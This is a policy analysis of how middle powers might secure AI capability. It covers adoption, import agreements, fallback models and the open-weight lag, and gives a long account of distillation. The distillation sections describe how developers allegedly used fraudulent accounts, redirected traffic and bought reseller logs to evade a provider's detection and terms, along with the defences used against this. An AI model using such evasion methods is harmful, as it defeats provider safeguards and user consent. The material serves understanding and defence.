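Ding's theory is about depth of adoption, which lets a state raise productivity, and with it tax revenue and the resources it can spend on everything else. The adoption figures for open models look impressive at first. According to the Tony Blair Institute, 63% of companies already use an open model, 89% of firms that use AI rely on some open components, and small and medium-sized firms are adopting open models faster than large ones.

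But these figures count users, and a company where two programmers try out a model counts as much as one that has reorganised its whole claims department around it. In the roundtable on Ding's book, the historian Victor Seow asked what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measure. The British government's experience with Redbox shows why this matters. The government's own AI team built the tool to analyse complex documents, but most officials just wanted secure access to an ordinary chatbot. As commercial products improved, the team retired it.

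Evidence that adoption raises output is stronger for older software than for AI models. The Tony Blair Institute cites an estimate that the average country's GDP would be 2.2% lower in the long run if no country contributed to open-source software. Another estimate put the value of such software to British business at £46.5 billion in 2020. These estimates support the idea that countries benefit from technology that others give away, but they are weak evidence about open-weight models, which firms have used for a much shorter time and which cost much more to run than a free programming language.

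Ding's theory predicts this lack of evidence, since he expects decades to pass between a technology's arrival and its effect on productivity. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the boom in productivity came in the following decade. So poor results today are only weak evidence against the theory. But Drezner notes in the roundtable that power transitions would then begin decades before anyone could observe them, which leaves politicians with little reason to act. He also objects that general-purpose technologies are hard to identify in advance. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea by measuring how many fields mention a technology in their patents.

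Ding's theory is also harder to apply to middle powers, because it is about great powers. All the countries in his historical cases ranked among the top six on a measure that combines the size and efficiency of their economies. If Switzerland adopted AI more thoroughly than any other country, it would become richer, but it would still be too small to overtake the United States. Wealth or expertise might bring it some influence, but Ding's cases don't support extending his theory to the claim that adoption alone would give a small country much say over how others develop AI.

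### Whether the history applies if AI improves itself

In Ding's cases, rivals had time to catch up with an invention and then adopt it more widely than the country that invented it. Steam engines and machine tools helped people make better machines, but people still did the designing. AI might increasingly do the research that produces better AI. A country with the best model could then use it to build the next one sooner, and its lead might grow while others were still training their workers. In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen similarly asked whether AI is a special case, since it might replace workers quickly and drive its own spread. Ding's published reply doesn't address that question.

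Suppose the benefit an economy gets from AI equals the value of its model times the share of suitable work in which people use it. The leading country uses the best model for 20% of that work. Another country uses AI for 30% of it, but with an open-weight model that is four months behind. The leading country benefits more only if its model is over 1.5 times as valuable as the open-weight one.

| The value of the best model doubles every | Value of a model four months behind | Follower's benefit compared with the leader's |
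| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 79% of the best | 119% |
| 4 months | 50% of the best | 75% |
| 1 month | 6% of the best | 9% |

When the value of AI doubles every year, the follower's wider adoption more than makes up for its older model. The two countries gain equally when the value doubles about every seven months, and the leader gains more when growth is faster. If AI speeds up its own development, the follower's position worsens, even though it is still only four months behind and uses AI more widely.

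The example assumes that a better model is always proportionately more valuable, which is false for routine work such as translating tax forms. The assumption is more plausible for scientific research or for finding unknown software flaws, where a harder problem usually remains to be solved. Even there, a faster researcher may have to wait for experiments, factories or clinical trials, and a country that organises these well could gain more than one with a better model.

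More capable AI could also make adoption easier. If agents can connect themselves to a company's records and rewrite its old software, firms will need fewer of the engineers that adoption depends on in Ding's theory. That would help countries that train engineers poorly and reduce the advantage of those that had invested in training them well. But the best agents might be available only from the leading developers.

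The Tony Blair Institute argues that investing in openness makes sense however the frontier develops, because efficient and adaptable systems will always be easier to adopt. That is a good reason to invest, but it doesn't show who will gain influence, because a country can benefit greatly from open-weight models and still fall further behind the country that trains the best ones.

In his written testimony to the US Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) said that his argument concerned economic growth and was less relevant to the other ways AI could affect national security. He accepted that putting innovation first may be right when the concern is prestige, control of global supply chains or military power.

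## The view that states should import the best models and keep open ones in reserve

Some writers accept parts of both arguments. They agree that a country gains most by using AI well, but they doubt that a model several months old is always good enough, and they don't expect middle powers to train a better one. They therefore favour importing the best models and keeping an open-weight one in reserve.

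Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has argued most fully for importing. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers were never going to win the race to build frontier AI, but that they can compete, and even lead, in adapting it to their governments and economies. Unlike the poorest countries, they have working industries and bureaucracies in which to use it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary, Leicht and Ball still see hard problems, including how to support citizens if income moves from wages to capital, and from the countries that use AI to those that build it. The more income moves this way, the less a country gains from adopting AI widely.

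### Why Leicht thinks good-enough models will not do

Leicht's essay *Import Imperatives* (early 2026) gives three reasons why a middle power needs models as good as its rivals'. The first is commercial. He expects AI to make markets more competitive, so that firms with slightly worse models lose customers to firms with better ones. His example is high-frequency trading, where companies spend heavily to be microseconds faster. But trading is an extreme case, because the fastest firm gets the trade. A furniture maker also competes on design and delivery, so a weaker model would hurt it less.

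The second reason is that officials have to deal with material that others produce with AI, such as regulatory filings, legal challenges and automated letters. A tax office might need a very good model to check a return that a company's AI has prepared to minimize the company's tax. Leicht offers this as a prediction, but it is a good objection to the idea that government work is mostly routine.

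The third is security. Attackers can steal leading models, get around their safeguards or download open-weight ones that are nearly as good, so a country with weaker AI would be at a disadvantage. Woodward and Rogoyski partly agree but point out that defenders can sort security logs, decide which flaws to patch first and review code without a frontier model.

A lag might also compound. Leicht notes in a later essay, *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms had had a two-month head start with Anthropic's Mythos. In a June interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he accepted that a few months may matter little in research as long as a new product takes 24 months to reach the market. If AI shortens that time, the country that starts earlier could patent its inventions first and use what it learns from each product to improve the next.

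### Why he advises against building

Leicht thinks middle powers are short of capital, energy, talent and chips, and that even their most ambitious projects aim only to match America's capacity of a year earlier. He told 80,000 Hours that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips to build a competitive model. That is $125 billion a year, two and a half times the annual investment that the European Commission's June package aims for. Washington could also refuse to export the chips, or block access to the American coding agents that the project's engineers would want. Leicht expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion if governments take six months to agree, and he doubts they will try.

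Leicht also warns that a cheaper national project can do harm by failing slowly. Ministers who have spent a few hundred million on a national developer don't want to admit that it has fallen behind, so they wait another year or make public bodies use its products. He would give such developers limited support and no protection from foreign competitors.

### What to buy, and on what terms

Leicht wants governments to negotiate national agreements with AI developers that would cover the state's own use and set conditions for sales to private firms. He considers downloading open-weight models an unreliable way to get frontier AI, because they are usually a generation behind and their developers may stop releasing them. He also considers ordinary subscriptions unreliable, because the developer can change the price or the range of models.

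These agreements should deal with three risks. First, a supplier may raise its prices or hold back its best version. Being able to switch easily to another model is a good defence against this. Second, a supplier may run short of computing power and serve its own country first, so a buyer should spread its contracts over data centres in several places. Third, a foreign government may cut off access, as Washington did in June 2026. To prepare for this, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national-security work and a fallback developer, somewhat behind the frontier, in a dependable allied country. He suggests European governments could share Mistral as their fallback.

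Leicht argues that nobody can stockpile AI capability, because a model needs chips whenever it runs. This is only partly true of open-weight models, since a state can store the weights almost for free, though not the computing time needed to run them.

He proposes that countries get better terms by offering computing power in exchange for access. A country would have a data centre of about a gigawatt built within one to two years, and a developer short of capacity would use it. In return, the developer would promise to sell its models in that country whenever it sells them in the United States. The developer would then have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions on that country.

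A promise of equal access would protect firms from falling behind American competitors, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. As Leicht acknowledges, the shutdown would not have broken such a promise, because Anthropic switched the model off for American customers too. Developers may also change their minds. Leicht reports that OpenAI has partly withdrawn from data-centre projects in Norway and Britain.

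### Woodward and Rogoyski's layers

Woodward and Rogoyski propose several protections, so that losing one does not leave a state helpless. The first is a set of guarantees between governments, like those that countries use for energy and defence supplies. The producing country would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies beforehand, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it cuts them off. Europe's decision to build Galileo shows the weakness of these guarantees. Woodward and Rogoyski's explanation for that decision is that even among friends "assurances are never fully credible".

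The other layers therefore have to work without the producer's cooperation. The costs below are the two authors' own order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What the state pays for | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own machines to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
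| Legal control over data, and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Fine-tuned models for national languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model | Gaps that commercial developers ignore |
| Staff who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what it buys |

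Small states can share some of these costs through regional supercomputers. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to train AI specialists and give them reasons to stay. But they put ordinary security, such as patching software and protecting passwords, ahead of training models. For a country with little money, they write, a pound spent protecting essential services "almost certainly buys more protection today" than one spent on training models.

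Britain has bought most of these layers but still depends on others. It has a respected state evaluator and plans to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Neither its computing capacity nor its evaluator protected British users in the June shutdown, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic.

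### Four routes, and how to keep a choice

Countries have different strengths to bargain with. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four routes: specialising in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing resources with other countries, or hedging by using several suppliers.

The Netherlands has specialised, largely through one company, ASML, which is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives the Dutch government something to bargain with. Predicting which niche will matter in ten years is difficult, and so is keeping hold of it. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

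The United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with the United States, offering capital and energy in exchange for advanced models and data centres. In return, it had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The European Union is the main example of sharing. Its members have joint supercomputers, research programmes and common rules, but they still rely mostly on American cloud companies.

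Japan hedges by using American chips, cloud services and frontier models while funding Japanese-language models for government services. Chatham House thinks open-weight models make hedging more practical, since a country can adapt several of them without depending on one supplier. But hedging requires engineers who can make different systems work together, and it may make all the suppliers' governments suspicious. Chatham House recommends it for countries like Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise and face no immediate threat to their existence.

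These routes can be combined. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj suggests that middle powers pool whatever the AI industry needs from them and use it to negotiate access to frontier models. If the coalition broke up, its members would have lost much less than $500 billion.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea go further and build some capacity together. They would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, and each would control how it uses the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care who operates a system and under whose laws. A country would use an American or Chinese open-weight model wherever it could adapt one safely and cheaply.

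The main tool Brookings proposes is government purchasing. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, while the EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for large AI data centres. If governments committed 1% of their purchases to suppliers from participating countries, those suppliers could expect €20 billion a year and borrow against it, as Airbus did with its first orders.

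Leicht objects to this kind of preference, arguing that a country that keeps out the best AI raises costs for its other industries, which then need protection as well. This risk is serious if a government applies the preference to office software throughout the economy, but much smaller for the control system of a water network, where security may justify a higher price.

### What makes a hedge work

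A fallback model is useful only if the state can start it quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough machines to run them, because a foreign government can shut down a hosting service as easily as Anthropic's. Eight to sixteen accelerators can hold a model the size of Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 to run it. At $2 an hour each, 64 accelerators cost about $1.1 million a year. A ministry could use them for routine work in normal times and postpone that work in a crisis.

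The fallback, which Woodward and Rogoyski call "a floor, not parity", also has to be good enough for the task. It may be fine for summarising documents but too weak for finding unknown software flaws, so a government needs to judge this separately for each service.

Finally, staff have to practise switching, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions, and software that works with one may fail with the other. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend regular tests. An invented example shows how much these tests can matter. A service stops when its supplier withdraws a model, and after the switch the fallback does either 80% or 95% of the original model's useful work. The last two columns show how many days' worth of normal service the state keeps.

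| Time needed to switch | Quality of the fallback | 19-day cut-off | One-year cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 80% | 14.4 days | 291 days |
| 14 days | 80% | 4.0 days | 281 days |
| 14 days | 95% | 4.8 days | 333 days |

Practice matters far more than the quality of the fallback in a cut-off as short as the one in June. Quality matters more if the cut-off lasts a year, and the fallback would also fall further behind unless someone released a newer model.

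The advocates of importing also disagree about how much to rely on the reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, which in practice means one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight model. Leicht thinks most countries should choose America as their main partner. He also told 80,000 Hours that a model four months behind doesn't help if the danger is other countries' four-month lead. An open-weight reserve can still keep hospitals and ministries working.

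### What the three views disagree about

Like those who think power stays at the frontier, supporters of importing believe that middle powers can't match the leading developers and that a government can cut off foreigners' access to models. But they think contracts, bargaining and a fallback can make dependence on foreign models tolerable. They agree with those who stress adoption that most countries will gain by using AI rather than by inventing it, though they think the quality of the model can limit those gains and would pay for better access.

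Leicht concedes that every strategy short of building a frontier model is a bet on how the technology and its suppliers will behave. The three views make different bets because they disagree about several questions of fact:

- **Can followers keep up on their own?** Leicht distinguishes a follower that repeats the leaders' work at nearly the same cost from one that learns from their models. The second is cheaper, but it needs the leaders to keep those models available.
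- **How much do a few months matter?** They matter a great deal to someone hunting for software flaws, and perhaps very little to a hospital. The answer for scientific research may depend on how far AI speeds it up.
- **Where does the worst danger come from?** It might come from new abilities inside a few companies, or from older ones that anyone can download. Leicht fears that a dependable open-weight follower would pass each dangerous ability to terrorists within months.
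- **Who gains when a country gives models away?** Adopters get cheap technology, but the releasing country may gain customers and influence over them.
- **Will suppliers keep supplying?** Woodward and Rogoyski expect Washington to use its new power again, while others may see June as an exception. Buyers of American models and users of Chinese open-weight ones both depend on decisions made abroad.
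- **Can a state understand and control what it runs?** A government that can't test a model won't know whether its fallback is good enough or safe, and one that can't enforce its rules has little say over the copies other people use.

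## How followers catch up with the leading models

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, estimates that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American companies spend on training and get models that are 90% to 95% as capable. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes him as evidence that giving models away costs less than it seems. The estimate is rough, and Lee has a stake in the industry.

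Followers save partly through good engineering, which they would keep if the leaders stopped selling access to their models. They also save through distillation, which works only while there is a stronger model to learn from.

### Copying a teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google gave it its best-known form in 2015, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" model. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. Ordinary training would show the student only the right word. Training on the teacher's probabilities also shows it that Sydney is four times as likely a mistake as Melbourne.

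Training then reduces a measure of disagreement called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each word, the developer multiplies the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, and adds up the results:

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.40) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.37

The sum falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. An outsider can rarely train a student this way from a closed model, because the service returns text with few or none of the model's probabilities.

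### Training on a stronger model's answers

Followers now usually train their own model, the student, on written answers from a stronger model, the teacher. They send the teacher many questions, keep the good answers, and train the student to predict them token by token. A written answer contains less information than the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token, so the student needs more examples. But if an answer includes the teacher's working, the student can learn the method as well as the result.

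DeepSeek tested this by taking existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and training them further on 800,000 samples generated with its own R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved on the first attempt. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

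| Model | Training in reasoning | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | None of this kind | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | R1's answers | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion | R1's answers | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama, 70 billion | R1's answers | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
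| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | The teacher itself | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics by a wide margin but did much worse at science and programming. Its 1.5 billion parameters probably can't hold enough knowledge for those subjects.

The most useful comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter models in the table. One Qwen model went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers. The other was trained on R1's answers and scored 25.6 points higher on the mathematics contest. None of the models trained on R1's answers matched R1 on any of the three tests, though DeepSeek left out a further round of reinforcement learning that it expected to raise their scores substantially.

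The data is also cheap. At 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 samples would come to 4 billion tokens. Even at $50 per million, the price of Fable 5's output in mid-2026, they would cost $200,000, while Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at roughly $200 million. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents carried by The Straits Times, reports a former Alibaba engineer's explanation that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. One of the documents, from November 2024, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

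### What followers do for themselves

Some savings come from a model's design. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 activates with its mixture of experts, and it took about eleven times as many GPU hours to train. The two ratios match partly by luck, since the chips and the engineering also differed, but the design probably explains much of the difference in hours.

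DeepSeek also reduced the computing needed for reinforcement learning. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, compares answers with one another instead. The model answers each question 16 times, and a program checks the results. If 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so a right answer scores about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely.

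DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, directly from the raw version of V3, without first showing it worked examples. Its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek said training R1 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips cost $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million for V3.

R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models through V3, the model it was built on. DeepSeek says that it trained the raw version of V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include outputs from OpenAI's models, but some of those pages contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written. To rule out help from o1, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a small Qwen mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI showed o1. Reinforcement learning took the Qwen model to 22.3% on the AIME, while its standard version scored 7.9%.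 The score is modest, but it shows that a developer can teach a model to reason without copying a reasoning model.

Followers also save money by sharing their work. Lee compares Chinese developers to a study group whose members build on one another's public releases. Kotasthane and colleagues cite Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who thinks much of America's spending on AI data centres pays for closed laboratories to duplicate each other's work. Chinese provinces also cover 20% to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model.

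Followers still need chips, and people dispute how many the Chinese companies have. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are covered by American export controls. If he is right, part of Moonshot's apparent efficiency comes from uncounted hardware.

Finally, followers know what to aim for, so they can skip most of the failed ideas that the leader paid to test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory makes an advance, takes the lead and then loses it as others work out what it did. By their benchmarks, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents.

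### The accusations of covert distillation

Distillation is legal, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have terms that restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first large figures. Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within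 24 hours.

By September Anthropic was naming seven Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals for five of them over periods of different lengths, so the last column of the table below converts the totals to daily averages.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
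| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not every exchange became training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of one batch of 3 million to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of its answers for training. The customers thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek.

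The American government made similar accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

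Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted an expert, Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later. In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

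Anthropic says it identified the companies through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It has published many details but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls that would hold them back. Still, the accusations are specific, and OpenAI and the American agencies have made similar ones. Large-scale covert distillation probably took place, though the exact numbers are less certain.

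### Whether the defences work

Anthropic looks for patterns typical of distillation, such as thousands of near-identical requests from linked accounts, and bans the accounts. It can also ask suspicious users to prove their identity. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes saved answers less useful as training data. In October Anthropic reported that these measures cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The company estimated that its filters might block under 0.1% of harmless requests.

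Those figures cover only Anthropic's own service, and a distiller can switch to another company's models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Fable because the model's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company. The Information reported in the autumn that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences. That report relies on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK notes that no public technical evidence supports it.

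Companies can also buy users' conversations with Claude from resellers that provide access to the model and keep copies. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such conversations. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) thinks this trade will be harder to stop than direct collection. The buyer never contacts the American developer, so the developer has no account to ban.

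### How much of the catching up distillation explains

There is no good estimate of how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them gave a number.

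The counts of exchanges don't show how much of the followers' progress came from distillation. At 5,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 750 billion tokens, or 5% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is far too little to replace the main training run, but the final stages need much less text, and DeepSeek's student models improved greatly on 800,000 samples. Measuring distillation's share would require training the same large model twice, with and without the teacher's answers. DeepSeek's comparison of the two 32-billion-parameter models comes closest to this, but its result might not hold for a model with trillions of parameters built by a well-funded team.

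People also point to similarities between models. For example, Kimi K3 has identified itself as Claude when asked what it is. This is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and a model could learn the name from it.

Kimi K3's uneven skills offer a better clue. It does well on general tests but fell far behind the leading American models in the July hacking tests by British and American evaluators. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a set of Claude's answers would give Kimi few examples to learn from. If that is right, distillation explains a lot of the catching up, since followers lag badly in the skill they couldn't copy.

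But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking, and Anthropic's own research also gives reason for doubt. It found that distilling a frontier model can improve dangerous skills in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. This should have helped Kimi K3 more than it apparently did.

### Whether a follower can pass its teacher

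A follower's model that only imitates the leader's will stay behind it, but a follower can do more than imitate when it can check the answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on one attempt, and found a correct solution to 90.0% of them when it had 64 attempts at each. A follower could collect many attempts from the leader's model, discard the wrong ones and train its own model on the rest, which would include correct solutions to problems that the leader's model usually gets wrong. It could then train its model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not the leader's model could have found them.

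This works best for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. A diplomatic briefing is harder to check, so the follower depends more on the teacher model's judgement.

Followers have already caught up on some measures. DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, though Cloutier and colleagues say OpenAI had been making its models cheaper and faster rather than smarter. In August 2026, Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the researchers' combined benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. The difference arises partly because a developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test.

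Staying ahead would be harder than catching up. A follower that took the lead would lose much of its cost advantage, because it would have no stronger model to learn from and would have to pay for its own failed experiments. According to Cloutier and colleagues, closed laboratories started each new era. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned in 2024 that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human ability may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

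Whether closing access to the leading models would widen the gap depends on what share of followers' progress comes from those models' outputs, which nobody has measured. Suppose the lag is steady at four months, so followers gain as much capability each month as the leaders do. If the leaders then cut off all access to their outputs and followers found no replacement, the lag would grow each month by that fraction of a month.

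| Share of followers' progress that came from leaders' outputs | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 10 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 26 months |

These figures probably overstate the effect of a real restriction, because followers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, buy saved conversations or use each other's models as teachers. Leading companies also need to sell their models' answers to earn money. They can fully protect a model only by keeping it from the public. Anthropic does this with Mythos and has seen no attempts to distil it. But keeping a model private also denies it to most foreign governments and companies.

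### Following the followers

A middle power can use the same methods with an open-weight model as its teacher. Because it runs the teacher itself, it can read all the probabilities and use Hinton's original method, which Moonshot can't do with Claude. R1's licence allows anyone to use it as a teacher. A health ministry could generate a few hundred thousand answers in its own language, have doctors check a sample, and train a small model to run in clinics.

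The ministry's model would learn from a model that had itself learned from another, though, and would normally lag behind both. If American developers stopped distillation and Chinese progress slowed, countries that rely on Chinese models would slow down too, even though they hadn't broken anyone's terms. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction Chinese companies whose distillation crosses into theft. Sanctions wouldn't affect weights that a state has already stored, but they might make it harder to buy services or support from the developer.

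Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over one ten-day period, including some that contained working passwords from major Chinese companies. This is a more immediate reason for caution, because a ministry that used such a service to avoid American suppliers could have sent its documents to an American company without knowing it. A ministry can avoid this by running the downloaded weights on its own machines.

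Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to use both American and Chinese models without depending on either, and to focus its own effort on applications, industrial data and fine-tuning for particular fields. Hospital records and factory measurements are worth investing in because a country can use them to improve whichever model it adopts next.

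## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Epoch AI's four-month lag is an average over the first five months of 2026 on one index. Other measurements range from about three to ten months, partly because researchers test different skills and partly because they disagree about when an open model has caught up.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

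In October 2025 Epoch AI measured the lag over almost three years of releases by counting how many months open-weight models took to match each score that closed models had reached. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

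In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the measurement with a different method. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

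This rule is lenient toward open-weight models and gives the four-month average lag. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

Because the method changed and four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval, the two results don't show that the lag grew from three months to four.

Both measurements concern the largest open-weight models, which need a server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. That finding is more relevant to governments or firms that can't afford a server.

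### Why eight points are not four months

Epoch also found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model scored an average of 8 points below the best closed one, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

The 8 points and the four months don't match. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes 6.9 months. At 15 points a year, it takes 6.4 months, and the score rises only 5 points in four months.

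The generous rule about ties explains most of the difference. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on a strict count Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But both scores are uncertain by several points, so a gap of 1.9 can count as a tie. Counting it as one shortens the lag in months without changing the gap in points.

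The best closed score also rises in jumps. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, raising the top score in Epoch's table from 157.7 to 159.4. The gap in points grew overnight by about six weeks' worth of average progress, although the gap in months grew by only one day.

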